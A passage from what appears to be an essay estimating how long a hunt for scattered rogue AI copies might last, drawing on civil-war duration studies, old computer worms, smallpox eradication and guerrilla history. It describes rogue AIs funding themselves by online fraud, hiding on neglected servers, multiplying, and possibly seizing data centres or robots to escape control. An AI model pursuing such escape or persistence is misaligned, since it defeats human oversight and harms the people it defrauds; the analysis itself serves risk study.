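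Illegal income may prolong wars, but long wars also give rebels more time to take up smuggling. Wars over land between local people and settlers from the country's majority group, often fought in remote regions, also lasted unusually long. *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict* (Buhaug, Gates and Lujala, 2009) found that wars also tended to last longer when they were fought far from the capital or when rebels had a base along a remote border.

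Scattered AIs could have equivalents of both advantages. They could use online fraud in place of contraband, and neglected machines or servers in countries whose governments refused to help stop them in place of remote bases. Taken literally, the comparison implies that the conflict would last decades.

Twenty-eight years is probably too long for a conflict with scattered rogue AIs. Guerrillas can get by with local food and old rifles, but AI needs chips and a lot of electricity, both of which come from suppliers that governments can inspect. Rebel armies also change slowly, while AI abilities have recently doubled within months. It would be very surprising for a balance to last 28 years unless AI progress had almost stopped. Either the rogue copies would become much more dangerous, or people with better AI would become much better at finding them.

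### What old computer worms suggest

Malicious software can stay on computers for years after its makers have abandoned it. The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Security companies and researchers soon took over the web addresses its makers could have used to send it orders, and the makers abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million machines still carried the worm six years later, and that national clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference.

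If six million machines had the worm at the peak, the number fell by only about 2.5% a month. At that pace, the last infection would disappear more than 50 years after the first. The worm lasted without anyone fighting to preserve it, because owners didn't know about it or had no reason to care about a program that did them so little harm.

The most damaging computer worms did their harm quickly. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, disrupting Britain's National Health Service, and NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. As Guan and colleagues point out, both relied on a fixed set of flaws, so people could stop the spread by fixing those, since neither worm could find new ones.

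A long-lived AI worm could remain more dangerous than Conficker did. Conficker is also a poor guide to how long an AI infection would last, because it used so little computing power that a computer could carry it for years without slowing down noticeably. An AI copy running on a powerful chip would increase somebody's electricity bill or delay somebody's work, and that person would probably investigate.

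### How the hunt could end

Eradicating scattered rogue AIs would require people to keep removing copies faster than they multiplied, long after most of the public had lost interest. It would also be hard to know when every copy was gone. Smallpox had visible symptoms and infected only humans, yet health officials still waited about two years after the last natural case, in 1977, before declaring it eradicated. A copy of a model on an unplugged disk would give no sign that it was there. But governments would not need to find every disk if they could ensure that nobody could run the model unnoticed.

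People might instead **tolerate a low level of rogue activity**, much as they tolerate ordinary cybercrime, because the last few copies would take the most effort to find. In Peru, police captured the leader of the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992 and the war soon faded, but remnants have survived in coca-growing valleys for more than 30 years. Tolerating the remaining AI copies would be safe only as long as they stayed weak.

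A **settlement** would be difficult if the copies had no leader who could bind the others. Colombia's largest guerrilla group, the FARC, signed a peace agreement in 2016 after more than 50 years of fighting, and some of its members refused to disarm even though it had a clear chain of command. People could instead offer each copy something in return for surrendering, such as safe storage or limited computing time. The number of copies could start to fall even if only a few accepted. If copies double every month and people remove 45% of them, their number grows by 10% a month. If one in ten of the remaining copies then surrenders each month, their number shrinks by 1% a month.

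The hunt could also escalate into a war that the AI side might win. More than 80,000 Chinese Communists set out in October 1934, and fewer than 10,000 reached a remote base in Shaanxi a year later. Japan's full-scale invasion in 1937 then forced the Nationalist government to fight another enemy, and by 1949 the Communists ruled China.

Scattered AIs might get a similar opening if two governments went to war, or if a government sheltered them to use against a rival. They might also seize a large data centre or control enough robots to maintain their own hardware. People who had learned to live with 26,000 weak copies might not notice the change, because the number of copies could stay the same while each became much more capable.
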